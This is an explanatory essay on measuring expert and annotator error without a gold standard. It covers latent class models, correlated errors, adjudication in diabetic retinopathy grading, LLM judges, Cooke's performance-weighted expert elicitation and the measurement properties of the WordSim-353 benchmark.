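The estimates can also be imprecise, even when there are as many frequencies as unknowns. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes how the statisticians Gastwirth and Sinclair applied the Hui–Walter method to 411 American criminal trials from the 1950s, with the judge and the jury as the two experts and burglary and car theft as the two populations. The estimated rate at which judges would convict defendants who should go free was 0%, but its standard error was 40 percentage points, so the data hardly constrain it. Independence is also hard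 to defend here, because a convincing but mistaken witness could mislead both judge and jury.

Spencer's own analysis of 271 trials from 2000–01 also used ratings of the strength of the evidence. It estimated the wrongful conviction rate at 37% for judges and 25% for juries. The trials were different and Spencer warns against generalising from them, so the large difference in results may not be due to the model alone.

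### A hundred items that mislead nine experts in ten

An invented example shows what happens when experts share errors. Ten experts answer a yes-or-no question about 1,000 items. For 900 of the items, half of which are truly positive, each expert has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The other 100 items are all positive but look negative, like tumours that resemble healthy tissue. Nine experts answer "no" to all 100. The tenth, who has seen such cases before, answers "yes" to all of them.

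With the error rates that best fit these labels, the Dawid–Skene model classes all 100 as negative. It does so with near certainty because it treats the nine wrong answers as separate pieces of evidence. It then counts the tenth expert's correct answers as false alarms.

| | True sensitivity | Estimated sensitivity | True specificity | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine | 78% | 95% | 95% | 96% |
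| The tenth expert | 96% | 95% | 95% | 78% |

Each of the nine experts is wrong on 14.5% of all items and the tenth on 4.5%, but the model reverses these rates, estimating 4.5% for each of the nine and 14.5% for the tenth. If the expert who judged the misleading items correctly varied from item to item, all ten would look about equally good, and none would stand out as worth asking.

An attentive analyst might notice that about 114 items have nine "no" answers and a "yes" from the tenth expert, whereas the fitted model predicts only 84. This mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not who is mistaken. If the 100 items were really negative and the tenth expert tended to see tumours in tissue of this kind, all 10,000 labels would be the same, so no calculation based on them alone could distinguish the two situations.

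Adding more annotators does not necessarily help. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, study AI models that judge other systems' answers and may share training data and weaknesses. They construct a case in which every judge does better than chance, but most of the judges choose the wrong answer together on a fixed share of the items. A method that assumes the judges err independently keeps making these errors however many judges there are.

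A method can do much better if it accounts for how the judges' answers depend on each other. In this case, the judges mostly agree on items of one class, whether rightly or wrongly, and split on items of the other. Strong agreement in either direction therefore identifies the first class, but only someone who knows that the judges behave this way can use it.

### Different error rates from the same data

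Spencer discusses three tests for hearing impairment to which Pepe and Janes had applied the independence model. The 666 people tested also had a reference examination, so the real error rates are available for comparison.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, by reference | 40.1% | 36.0% | 53.7% |
| False positives, by model | 12.9% | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| Missed cases, by reference | 33.6% | 37.5% | 24.9% |
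| Missed cases, by model | 15.9% | 23.8% | 10.2% |

All six of the model's error rates are far too low, and its estimate of the prevalence is 54%, compared with 42% by the reference. Yet both sets of figures imply almost the same share of positive results. For test 1, the reference figures give 0.42 × 0.664 + 0.58 × 0.401 and the model's give 0.54 × 0.841 + 0.46 × 0.129, both about 51%. With only three tests, there are no spare frequencies with which to detect the mistake.

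Spencer explains why the errors tend in this direction, building on work by Uebersax from 1988. The model constructs its hidden class to account for the agreement between the tests, and that class need not be the condition anyone wants to detect. Let α be a test's false positive rate according to the model, β its rate of missed cases, and w the share of truly healthy people whom the model places in the impaired class. If the result depends only on the model's class, the true false positive rate is

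(1 − w) × α + w × (1 − β).

This is an average of α and 1 − β. For any test that does better than chance, 1 − β is larger than α, so the true rate cannot be lower than α. The same argument applies to missed cases. Solving for w in the hearing data gives between 36% and 38% for all three tests, which suggests that the model puts more than a third of the people with normal hearing in the impaired class. This seems to happen because the tests tend to misclassify the same people.

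A survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates shows the same effect. Researchers asked them in three ways whether they had ever received a D or a failing grade, then checked their records. The model estimated that 2.1% of those with such a grade had denied it when asked directly, but the records showed that 26.2% had. Someone who has forgotten a bad grade, or doesn't want to admit it, will probably deny it however the question is worded, and the model counted these consistent denials as correct answers.

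In *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, Pepe and Janes (2007) derived explicit formulas showing how the latent class model calculates error rates from the agreement among three tests. They conclude that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when the tests' errors are not independent.

The obvious response is to include dependence in the model. Erosheva and Joutard describe two common ways to do this in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*. Researchers can assume that cases vary along a continuous scale that affects several tests at once, or that cases are a mixture of distinct kinds, such as easy and hard. Albert and Dodd (2004) compared models of this type in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*. According to a summary by NIH, the American medical research agency, the estimated error rates depended on which form of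 dependence was assumed, and researchers could almost never tell from the data which form was right. Two research teams could therefore analyse the same labels, both find that their model fits well, and publish different error rates for the same experts.

### How far can checks of fit help?

Checks of fit are still useful for rejecting a bad model. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, applied the Dawid–Skene model to thousands of dental X-rays that the same five dentists had checked for decay. They used the fitted model to simulate sets of ratings, then compared these with the real ones, for example on how many X-rays received a given number of positive votes. The simulated ratings did not match the real ones, so the researchers rejected the model. The only models that passed allowed X-rays to differ in difficulty and gave each dentist a separate sensitivity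 and specificity.

In a simple form of such a model, the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d))),

where a is the dentist's ability on that class of item and d is the item's difficulty. This accounts for one source of dependence, since a hard X-ray raises every dentist's chance of error. It would still not rescue the 100 misleading items. An expert who is right 95% of the time on an average item has an ability of 2.9. For such experts to be right only 10% of the time, the difficulty would have to be about 5.1, but Han and colleagues assume that difficulties are scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The model would find an easy negative item a much more plausible explanation for nine "no" answers. Han and colleagues describe what they infer as "consensus categories", which is a more accurate name for it than the truth.

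Checks of fit are also poor at showing which experts share errors. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, where only tests 1 and 2 shared errors, and only among ill patients. It then fitted the independence model and looked for pairs of tests that agreed more or less often than the model predicted. This common check picked out the right pair in 12% of the datasets, and wrongly suggested a dependence between tests 3 and 4 in 65%. A likely reason is that the hidden class shifts towards whatever tests 1 and 2 have in common, so it no longer fully explains the agreement between tests 3 and 4 that comes from patients' true disease status.

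The check found no sign of a poor fit in 26% of the datasets. The model typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two dependent tests by about nine percentage points, and in the worst cases by about 40. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues had already shown in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* that tests of overall fit can miss such dependence, especially in small samples.

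### One shared truth or several?

All these models assume that each item has a single true class. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that when people legitimately read a sentence in different ways, the Dawid–Skene model reduces their readings to one answer. An analyst then needs to know whether the experts are making errors or answering different questions.

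Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, address this with a model from the social sciences. On an underlying scale, annotator i's label for item j on occasion t is

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt.

Here μ_j is the true value, β_j is error caused by the item, ρ_i is the annotator's lasting tendency, and σ_ijt is variation between occasions, for example from tiredness. On a subjective question, such as whether a remark is offensive, each annotator may have an individual truth, μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is that person's stable interpretation of the item. An annotator can then be wrong only by departing from their own considered view.

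The formula also shows why shared errors are so hard to find. Both μ_j and β_j depend only on the item, so we can estimate their sum from the labels, but not each term separately. If many experts' measurements of a tumour centre on 1.9 mm, the tumour may be 1.9 mm across, or it may be 2.2 mm across and the experts may all underestimate it by 0.3 mm.

Chew and colleagues use data in which annotators judge each other's labels to test whether one shared truth or several individual ones describe the labels better. They model the log-odds that a judge accepts an annotator's label for an item as an average plus separate effects for the annotator, the judge, the item and the annotator-judge pair. If there is one shared truth, they expect the differences between items to be much larger than the other three effects. If there are individual truths, they expect the differences between annotators and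 between pairs to be much larger than those between items.

They tested this on VariErr, a collection of 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, the same annotators judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without being told who had written them.

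| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Pair of annotator and judge | 0.23 |
| Annotator | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe these data better than a single truth, but by their own criterion the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The item variance is four times the pair variance and far above the annotator variance, which is the opposite of what they expect from individual truths. A single truth does not fit well either, because the largest variance is between judges, which seems to reflect differences in strictness. A typical judge accepts about 90% of labels, while a judge one standard deviation stricter accepts 76% and a judge one standard deviation more lenient accepts 97%. People can differ in how readily they accept an explanation even when they agree about what the sentences mean.

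The pair effect is the most direct evidence of different interpretations, but it comes from only 16 combinations of four people, including each person judging their own labels. A tendency to approve of one's own reasoning would alone produce some pair variance. Chew and colleagues caution that two annotators may agree because they had the same training or use the same shortcut, such as relying on how many words the sentences share.

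Their other results need similar care. When they treated the consensus label as the truth, the odds of an error were nine times higher on ambiguous items. But an item counted as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it, so the finding is partly circular. When they instead treated each annotator's later judgement of their own label as the truth, ambiguity was associated with fewer errors, and the differences between people were large. Those differences may again come from how strictly each person judged, since people were judging their own labels. The estimate for variation between occasions does not measure repeatability, because the two "occasions" are two ways of scoring the same label.

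The framework is most useful for planning a study. Separating its components requires several experts to label the same items, relabel some of them blind, and later review their own and their colleagues' answers. If all the experts made the same mistake and stood by it, this design would still record it as the truth.

### Evidence from outside the labels

To detect an error that experts share, someone has to find the true value of at least some items by another method. According to NIH, Albert and Dodd showed in a follow-up study that a small percentage of cases with a definitive result is enough to make the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed dependence between experts' errors. In the example of 1,000 items, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 100 misleading ones (1 − 0.9³⁰). A random sample of 300 would estimate the share of misleading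 items to within three or four percentage points.

The sample has to include items on which the experts agree, and the check must not have the same weakness as the experts. Because the university's records did not depend on anyone's memory or candour, they revealed the graduates' wrong answers.

Knowing how errors arise can also help, by showing which experts or tests are likely to share them. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, give the example of four tests for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. Two detect antibodies and the other two are more likely to be positive when the blood contains many parasites, so it makes sense to link the tests within each pair. In their simulations, models with the correct links performed much better than the independence model, though still unevenly. When the researchers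 did not specify the links, the results were reasonable only if the dependence was confined to either the ill or the healthy patients.

For a group of experts, the corresponding information is who trained together, which guidelines they followed and what they knew about a case before they judged it. This is easy to record while the experts are working but difficult to reconstruct later. The analyst can use it to see where to suspect shared errors, and so which items to check first, but not to determine which answer is right.

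## Does combining several experts remove their errors?

A team that cannot find the true values may still hope to get closer to them by asking more people. Suppose that three experts answer a yes-or-no question independently, and that each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%.

If a misleading case lowers each expert's chance of being right to 40%, the same calculation gives 0.064 + 0.288 = 35.2%, so the vote is less reliable than a single opinion.

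Most collections contain both ordinary and misleading cases. In a hypothetical example, each expert is right 90% of the time on 800 ordinary cases and 40% of the time on 200 misleading ones.

| Experts voting | Right on ordinary cases | Right on misleading cases | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 85.7% |
| 11 | almost 100% | 24.7% | 84.9% |
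| 101 | almost 100% | 2% | 80.4% |

A panel of five experts is the most accurate here. A panel of 101 is hardly more accurate than a single expert, because it gets almost every misleading case wrong. Its wrong labels also have clear majorities, so they look trustworthy.

### Why an average stops improving

Averages of measurements have a similar limit. Let b be the bias that all the experts share, v the variance of each expert's remaining error, and r the correlation between two experts' remaining errors on the same case. A blurred image that leads everyone to overestimate a tumour, for example, makes r larger. The variance of the average of n experts is the sum of n variances v and n(n − 1) covariances rv, divided by n². Adding the squared bias gives the mean squared error:

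b² + v × (r + (1 − r)/n).

Only the last term shrinks as n grows, so the error cannot fall below b² + vr. Suppose experts measure tumours 0.1 mm too small on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 mm and a correlation of 0.3.

| Experts | Mean squared error (mm²) | Square root (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.19 |
| Unlimited | 0.037 | 0.19 |

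Combining three experts gives two thirds of the possible improvement. If the experts had no bias and their errors were independent, the value in the last column would fall to 0.03 mm for a hundred experts.

Economists' forecasts show how far real experts are from that ideal. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, analysed almost 10,000 sets of forecasts from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional forecasters. The average forecast beat most of the forecasters in fewer than 70% of the sets, and beat all of them in fewer than 2%. When they replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who had no bias, the average beat most individuals almost every time.

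People sometimes defend averaging with the theorem that the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their estimates. If the true value is 10 and three experts say 12, 14 and 16, their average is off by 4. Its squared error is 16, which is 18.67 (the individuals' average) minus 2.67 (the variance). The average therefore can't do worse than the individuals do on average, but it can do worse than most of them. In one set of forecasts, it was worse than about 85% of the forecasters. A more varied group isn't necessarily more accurate, because the individual errors may grow with the variety. In the economists' forecasts, the average tended to have larger errors when the economists disagreed more.

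### Voting and discussion in diabetic eye disease

A vote uses only the experts' answers, but in adjudication by discussion they also hear each other's reasons, so someone who has noticed a small lesion can point it out to the rest. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared the two methods on retinal photographs from people screened for diabetic retinopathy. Three retina specialists independently graded the disease in 1,813 usable photographs as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced stage). They then discussed each photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

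The consensus differed from the specialists' majority vote on 113 photographs and was more severe on 97 of them. The majority had missed 25 of the 210 photographs that the consensus graded as moderate or worse, and had seen no retinopathy in 22 of those 25. Random slips would not explain this pattern, because 1,478 of the photographs showed no disease. Such slips would mostly have made healthy eyes look diseased, and discussion would then have lowered more grades than it raised. The vote seems to have failed mainly where two of the three specialists overlooked the same sign, as when two of three breast pathologists at first missed a tiny cancer. Discussion itself may also push grades up, because a person who can point at a spot is more persuasive than two who saw nothing.

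Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and their majority grade differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 of them. A retina specialist reviewed these and assigned a likely reason to each disagreement. The most common, at 36%, was missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. Another 20% involved artefacts such as dust on the lens, which the ophthalmologists had usually mistaken for disease. The same speck can appear in many photographs from one camera, so the mistake can repeat. In 16%, the two groups disagreed about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, a distinction that can by itself determine whether the disease is graded mild or moderate.

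Some of the discussion was about the grading rules rather than what the photographs showed. For instance, the official definitions did not settle whether certain eyes with many haemorrhages should be graded moderate or severe, so the specialists agreed on more precise definitions. They said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in practice.

Krause and colleagues then measured how well three versions of an AI model detected moderate or worse disease. The figures are AUCs, where 1 is perfect.

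| Reference | Original model | Original model with sharper images | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Specialists' consensus | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The majority vote made the two earlier versions look better than the consensus did, so it understated how much the model had improved. For mild or worse disease, sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus but only slightly against the majority vote. Mild disease often appears only as microaneurysms, which voters often miss and which may cover less than one pixel in the smaller images. A developer who relied on the vote might have concluded that sharper images were not worth the trouble.

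The consensus also showed how much individual graders missed. On their own, the specialists had detected 74% to 82% of moderate or worse disease, even though they had helped to make the consensus, and the ophthalmologists had detected 75% to 76%. If the reference had been a majority vote, cases that two of the three voters overlooked would not have counted as missed. The final model detected 97%, but it also raised false alarms on 7.7% of the other photographs, compared with 0.7% to 2.5% for the individual doctors.

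This is good evidence that discussion finds lesions that a vote misses, but it does not show that the consensus was correct. The specialists had only the photographs, and no second panel repeated the discussion. The result is also old, and a review of approved eye software by Ong and colleagues showed that later developers have not settled on a single method. Cost is one obstacle to adjudication. Krause and colleagues limited it by adjudicating only the test photographs and 3,737 others used to make choices about the model's design. They trained the model on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades.

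### Medical experts and fact-checkers as adjudicators

The outcome of adjudication also depends on who adjudicates. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) compared two kinds of adjudicator on chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. First, a group of medical professionals, students and AI researchers looked for factual errors in each section of the answers. They disagreed on 402 of the 1,741 sections that had at least two readers, and unanimously found an error in only six. OpenAI's GPT-5, acting as an automatic judge, flagged hundreds more.

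Medical experts then judged 834 doubtful sections using their own knowledge, and fact-checkers judged the same sections by looking for published evidence. The two groups gave the same verdict on 73% of them. In 18% only the medical experts found an error, and in 9% only the fact-checkers did.

Agreement within each group was not much better. Two medical experts judging the same section agreed 81% of the time, but they marked so many sections as wrong that they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time, compared with about 62% by chance.

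The measured quality of GPT-5 as an error detector depended heavily on the reference.

| Reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sections on which the first readers were unanimous | 2% | 83% | 4% |
| The same, plus medical experts' verdicts | 90% | 71% | 80% |
| The same, plus fact-checkers' verdicts | 90% | 80% | 85% |

Anyone using only the unanimous labels would have dismissed GPT-5 as useless, because nearly every section is labelled correct and GPT-5's flags therefore count as false alarms. Each group of adjudicators judged most of these flags to be right. An individual first reader found only about a fifth of the errors that the adjudicators confirmed.

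The high scores overstate GPT-5's accuracy, however, because its own flags helped determine which sections the adjudicators saw. If GPT-5 and all the first readers missed an error, that section usually stayed in the reference as correct. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again, its new answers had lower precision and recall. The adjudicators also read the comments on each flag, and some medical experts who had first seen no error changed their minds afterwards. They may have learned something from the comments, but a persuasive, mistaken comment could also have changed their minds.

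Some of the "missed" errors reflect a change in the task. The instructions told the first readers that they need not check references, while the adjudicators sometimes counted bad citations or missing information as errors. The same problem affects a test on another dataset, MedExpert, in which experts had marked errors in chatbots' medical answers. GPT-5 flagged sections that the experts had not, and medical adjudicators confirmed errors in 78% of a sample of these sections. However, some of these errors may have been outside what MedExpert's creators meant to record.

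### How seniority and group pressure affect a panel

Discussion helps when the person who is right persuades the others. A confident or senior colleague can also persuade them of something false. Suppose a senior expert is right 85% of the time and two juniors are each right 80% of the time. If all three vote independently, the majority is right in

0.85 × (1 − 0.2²) + 0.15 × 0.8² = 91.2% of cases.

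If the juniors always defer to the senior expert, the panel is right only 85% of the time, even though its members agree on every case. Deferring would beat voting only if the senior expert were right more than about 94% of the time. Having a senior grader settle disagreements is less extreme, because the junior graders' answer stands when they agree.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, list among the risks of bringing experts together dominant personalities and halo effects, in which a good impression of a person spreads to everything that person says. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in a task force report on health decisions titled *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, add that aiming for consensus can make a group appear more certain than its members are. They describe a compromise called IDEA, in which experts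 make estimates alone, discuss them with a facilitator, and then make new estimates alone, which the facilitator combines by a formula. The experts can learn from each other without having to agree in public, and comparing their first and final estimates shows how much the discussion changed them.

There is little direct evidence on whether such revisions help. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2022), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, gave people simulated medical data, asked for estimates, and then showed them a summary of a group's answers. Those who revised their estimates were neither more nor less accurate than those who did not. Bojke and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the benefits of repeated rounds and prefer to question experts individually. But people who revise may have started with worse estimates, so the comparison does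 not show whether revising helped them. It also provides little evidence about the effect of seniority, because participants saw a written summary and did not meet their superiors in person.

### Weighting experts by test questions

One can give more weight to experts who do well on a test, instead of treating them all equally or letting them settle on an answer. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method of this kind, the *classical model*, for uncertain quantities such as failure rates or sea-level rise. It weights experts by their answers to seed questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The Dawid–Skene model instead weights experts by how well they agree with each other.

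Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example from a study of food-borne illness. American inspectors tested 11,277 samples of raw minced beef in 2016, and the experts had to estimate how many contained salmonella. The answer was 200. For each such question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high number, which the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall below the low number, 45% between the low and the middle, 45% between the middle and the high, and 5% above the high.

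The *calibration score* measures how well an expert's results fit this pattern. For N seed questions, let s_k be the share of true values that fall in interval k, and p_k the expected share (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05). The method calculates

T = 2N × Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k)

and looks up the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the score. These are three possible results for ten questions:

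| Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The expert in the last row is badly overconfident, since six of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. The first two rows come from Hanea and Nane, who use them to warn against reading much into moderate differences in score. The two experts gave the same low and high numbers, and the one with the lower score had four middle estimates that were exactly right. The method counts a true value equal to the middle estimate as lying below it, which moved that expert's results away from the expected pattern. Hanea and Nane suggest treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good. Among 322 experts in studies before 2006, 73% scored below 0.05.

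An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless, so Cooke added an *information score*. If r_k is the fraction of the whole plausible range that the expert's interval k covers, the score for one question is

Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k),

averaged over all the seed questions. It rises as an expert's ranges get narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off that the analyst chooses to make the combined result score best. Calibration usually dominates, because it varies far more. If the overconfident expert in the table had twice the information score of the expert in the first row, the overconfident one would still receive less than half a per cent of their joint weight.

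The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their estimates directly would be a mistake. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps both original ranges as possibilities. In the beef question, the average of 48 experts' middle estimates was 533, while the middle of their combined distribution was close to the true 200, with or without performance weights.

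### Do the weights help on new questions?

Analysts use Cooke's classical model when they have no data on the quantity they want to know, so they can rarely check its final answers. Early comparisons with equal weighting scored both methods on the seed questions used to set the model's weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this favours Cooke's model, as does judging the results by the product of the model's own two scores. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, had already asked how the model would perform on questions not used to set the weights.

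In *cross-validation*, researchers hold back some seed questions, calculate the weights from the rest, and test the combined answers on the held-back questions. Colson and Cooke (2017) did this for 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. They set the weights with 80% of the questions and averaged the results over every possible choice of that 80%. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies, and performance weights had the higher score in 42.

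The advantage of performance weights comes from narrower ranges, not better calibration. On the held-back questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. But performance weights roughly doubled the information score in the 33 studies, which corresponds to ranges about half as wide. Whether this is an improvement depends on what a user needs, and multiplying the two scores is only one way to weigh width against calibration. The tests are small, because a study with ten seed questions leaves only two to test on.

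A measure outside Cooke's scoring provides some support. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of older studies which found that, in 74% of held-back predictions, the weighted group's middle estimate was closer to the true value than the equally weighted group's.

Some earlier tests found no significant advantage for performance weights. Several of them held back one question at a time, which Colson and Cooke consider unfair to these weights. In their example, a coin lands heads and tails equally often. One expert puts the probability of heads at 0.8 and another at 0.2, so both deserve the same weight. If a researcher holds back one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert, who then gets four times the weight of the second. The combined probability of the missing tail falls from 0.5 to 0.32. Holding back a head favours the second expert instead, so the weight always shifts towards the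 expert who gave the missing result the lower probability. The objection is fair, but Cooke was involved in both large cross-validation studies, so independent tests are desirable.

Performance weights make sense only if some experts are reliably better than others. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. If the differences between experts were due to luck, members of the shuffled panels should have differed from each other about as much as the real experts did. The real experts differed far more, and the probability of this happening by chance was less than one in a million.

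Weighting experts by performance does not remove an error that the whole panel shares. Performance weights gave a much larger advantage when the panel's best expert was well calibrated. When even the best expert did poorly, identifying that expert helped little.

### Seed questions and real questions

The method assumes that an expert who does well on the seed questions will also do well on the real ones. Cross-validation does not test this, because the questions held back are seed questions too. Hanea and Nane recommend seed questions from the same field, in the same format, and preferably about results nobody knows yet. Such questions may not exist. For a parasite newly found in one species of oyster, for example, analysts had to ask about the same parasite in another species and about a related parasite in the first. Hanea and Nane also cite studies in which experts who were better at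 estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other.

Soares and colleagues warn that the weights may favour experts who are well informed but biased. A doctor who helped to develop a treatment may know the published survival figures better than anyone and still be too optimistic about patients whom no trial has studied. That doctor would do well on seed questions about the published figures, and so would get a high weight when estimating survival for the unstudied patients.

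Seed questions can also be too similar. Analysts often ask about the same indicator in several regions or years, so one unexpected event can put many answers outside an expert's ranges. In simulations, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) found that the usual score could reject up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts instead of the intended 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. As with correlated experts, adding more does not solve the problem. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, the whole set can carry no more information than about 15 independent questions, however many are added.

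Cooke's formulas are for quantities on a continuous scale. Hanea and Nane note that a version for separate categories exists, but that it needs many more seed questions and has seldom been used. A team that labels slides or contracts can still use seed cases to estimate each expert's sensitivity and specificity, and weight their votes accordingly. The choice of seed cases matters just as much with this method. If everyone on the panel misreads the same 1% of slides, a random set of 20 seed slides has an 82% chance of containing none of them.

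## How should an expert panel be characterised as a measuring instrument?

However a team combines its experts' answers, people who use the labels need to know how much the answers would vary if the labelling were repeated, how far off they may be, and how small a difference they can show. Welty and colleagues want benchmark creators to publish these figures, and they try this on WordSim-353 (WS353), a set of 353 word pairs for testing programs that measure how similar two words are. A crowd rated the pairs, but the same properties apply to experts.

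| Property | What it covers | WS353 |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Everything needed to repeat the measurement | At least 13 people rate each pair from 0 to 10 |
| Principle | Why the procedure should work | An intuition that people can judge similarity and that averaging evens out their differences |
| Indication | The number the instrument gives | The mean rating |
| Approach to truth | What stands in for the true value | Nothing, except for the pair tiger–tiger |
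| Precision | Spread of repeated readings | Average standard deviation 1.7 |
| Repeatability | Spread under the same conditions | Krippendorff's alpha 0.59 |
| Reproducibility | Spread under changed conditions | Two re-runs with new raters |
| Resolution | Smallest detectable difference | 1.8 points |

The procedure includes details that few teams write down, such as the order of the cases. Someone who has just rated professor–botanist may give professor–cucumber a lower score than someone who has just rated money–laundering. Welty and colleagues therefore treat a change in the order as a change of instrument. A radiologist who has just seen a very large tumour may be affected in the same way.

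### Four systems on one benchmark

The standard deviation averages 1.7 but varies widely between word pairs. Precedent–antecedent had a mean of 6.04, but some raters gave it 0 and others 9.5. Welty and colleagues conclude that WS353 is "a low precision instrument". However, 1.7 describes the spread of individual ratings, and the benchmark uses the mean of 13 or more. If the raters' errors are independent, the standard error of that mean for 13 raters is 1.7/√13, or about 0.47, so two word pairs must differ by about 1.3 points before chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

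Welty and colleagues measured the resolution directly. They showed 13 raters two word pairs at a time and asked which pair was more similar, or whether the two were equally similar. For baseball–season and media–gain, whose means differ by 3.09, 92% chose the first. For computer–keyboard and planet–sun, which differ by 0.4, 80% saw no difference. Over 200 such comparisons, the choices agreed with the original means 95% of the time once the means were at least 1.8 apart. Of the 61,425 possible comparisons between word pairs in WS353, 46% fall below that limit. (Welty and colleagues write that less than half lie above it, but their own count of 33,359 is 54%.)

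They then looked at four published programs: the older ESA and TSA, and CLEAR and CLEAR+TSA. Researchers usually score such programs by rank correlation, which is 1 if the program puts the word pairs in the same order as the raters do and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| System | Original means | First re-run | Second re-run | Average against single raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESA | 0.739 | 0.643 | 0.563 | 0.498 |
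| TSA | 0.784 | 0.706 | 0.635 | 0.519 |
| CLEAR | 0.810 | 0.715 | 0.642 | 0.544 |
| CLEAR+TSA | 0.841 | 0.748 | 0.670 | 0.562 |

The re-runs used the original guidelines. In the first, 50 online workers supplied the 13 ratings per pair. Every system's score fell so far that the best score on the second re-run was below the worst score on the original data. Scores from different runs therefore cannot be compared.

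For the last column, Welty and colleagues scored each system against each of 13 original raters separately. The scores varied widely between raters, with a standard deviation above 0.1. Significance tests for the six pairs of systems gave p-values from 0.19 to 0.72, and Welty and colleagues conclude that WS353 cannot distinguish the four systems.

This conclusion is too strong. The published figures match a test for two separate groups of raters, but the same 13 people scored every system. A rater with unusual opinions lowers all four scores at once, which is not evidence of which system is better. A *paired* test removes this effect by comparing two systems' scores within each rater. Welty and colleagues do not give the figures needed for this test, but the difference between ESA and CLEAR+TSA would be significant if their scores correlated above about 0.63 across raters. That is likely,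 since the lowest and highest scores are similar for all the systems. For CLEAR and CLEAR+TSA, the correlation would have to exceed 0.97, so those two may really be indistinguishable.

The order of the systems also stayed the same in both re-runs. Four systems can be ordered in 24 ways, so chance differences between raters would seldom produce this result. But the re-runs used the same words, and a different set might change the order. The choice of indication also matters, because CLEAR came out well ahead of CLEAR+TSA when Welty and colleagues compared the distances between word pairs instead of their ranks.

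### Asking the same expert twice

Welty and colleagues use alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, as their figure for repeatability. JCGM's official definition of a *repeatability condition of measurement* requires the same procedure, operators and location, with repeated readings over a short period. Thirteen people who each rate a word pair once are 13 different operators, and readings by different operators usually vary more than one operator's readings within a short time (ISO, 1994). Alpha therefore mixes each person's inconsistency with lasting differences of opinion between people. WS353 contained only one repeated pair, money–cash, which is too little to estimate anyone's consistency.

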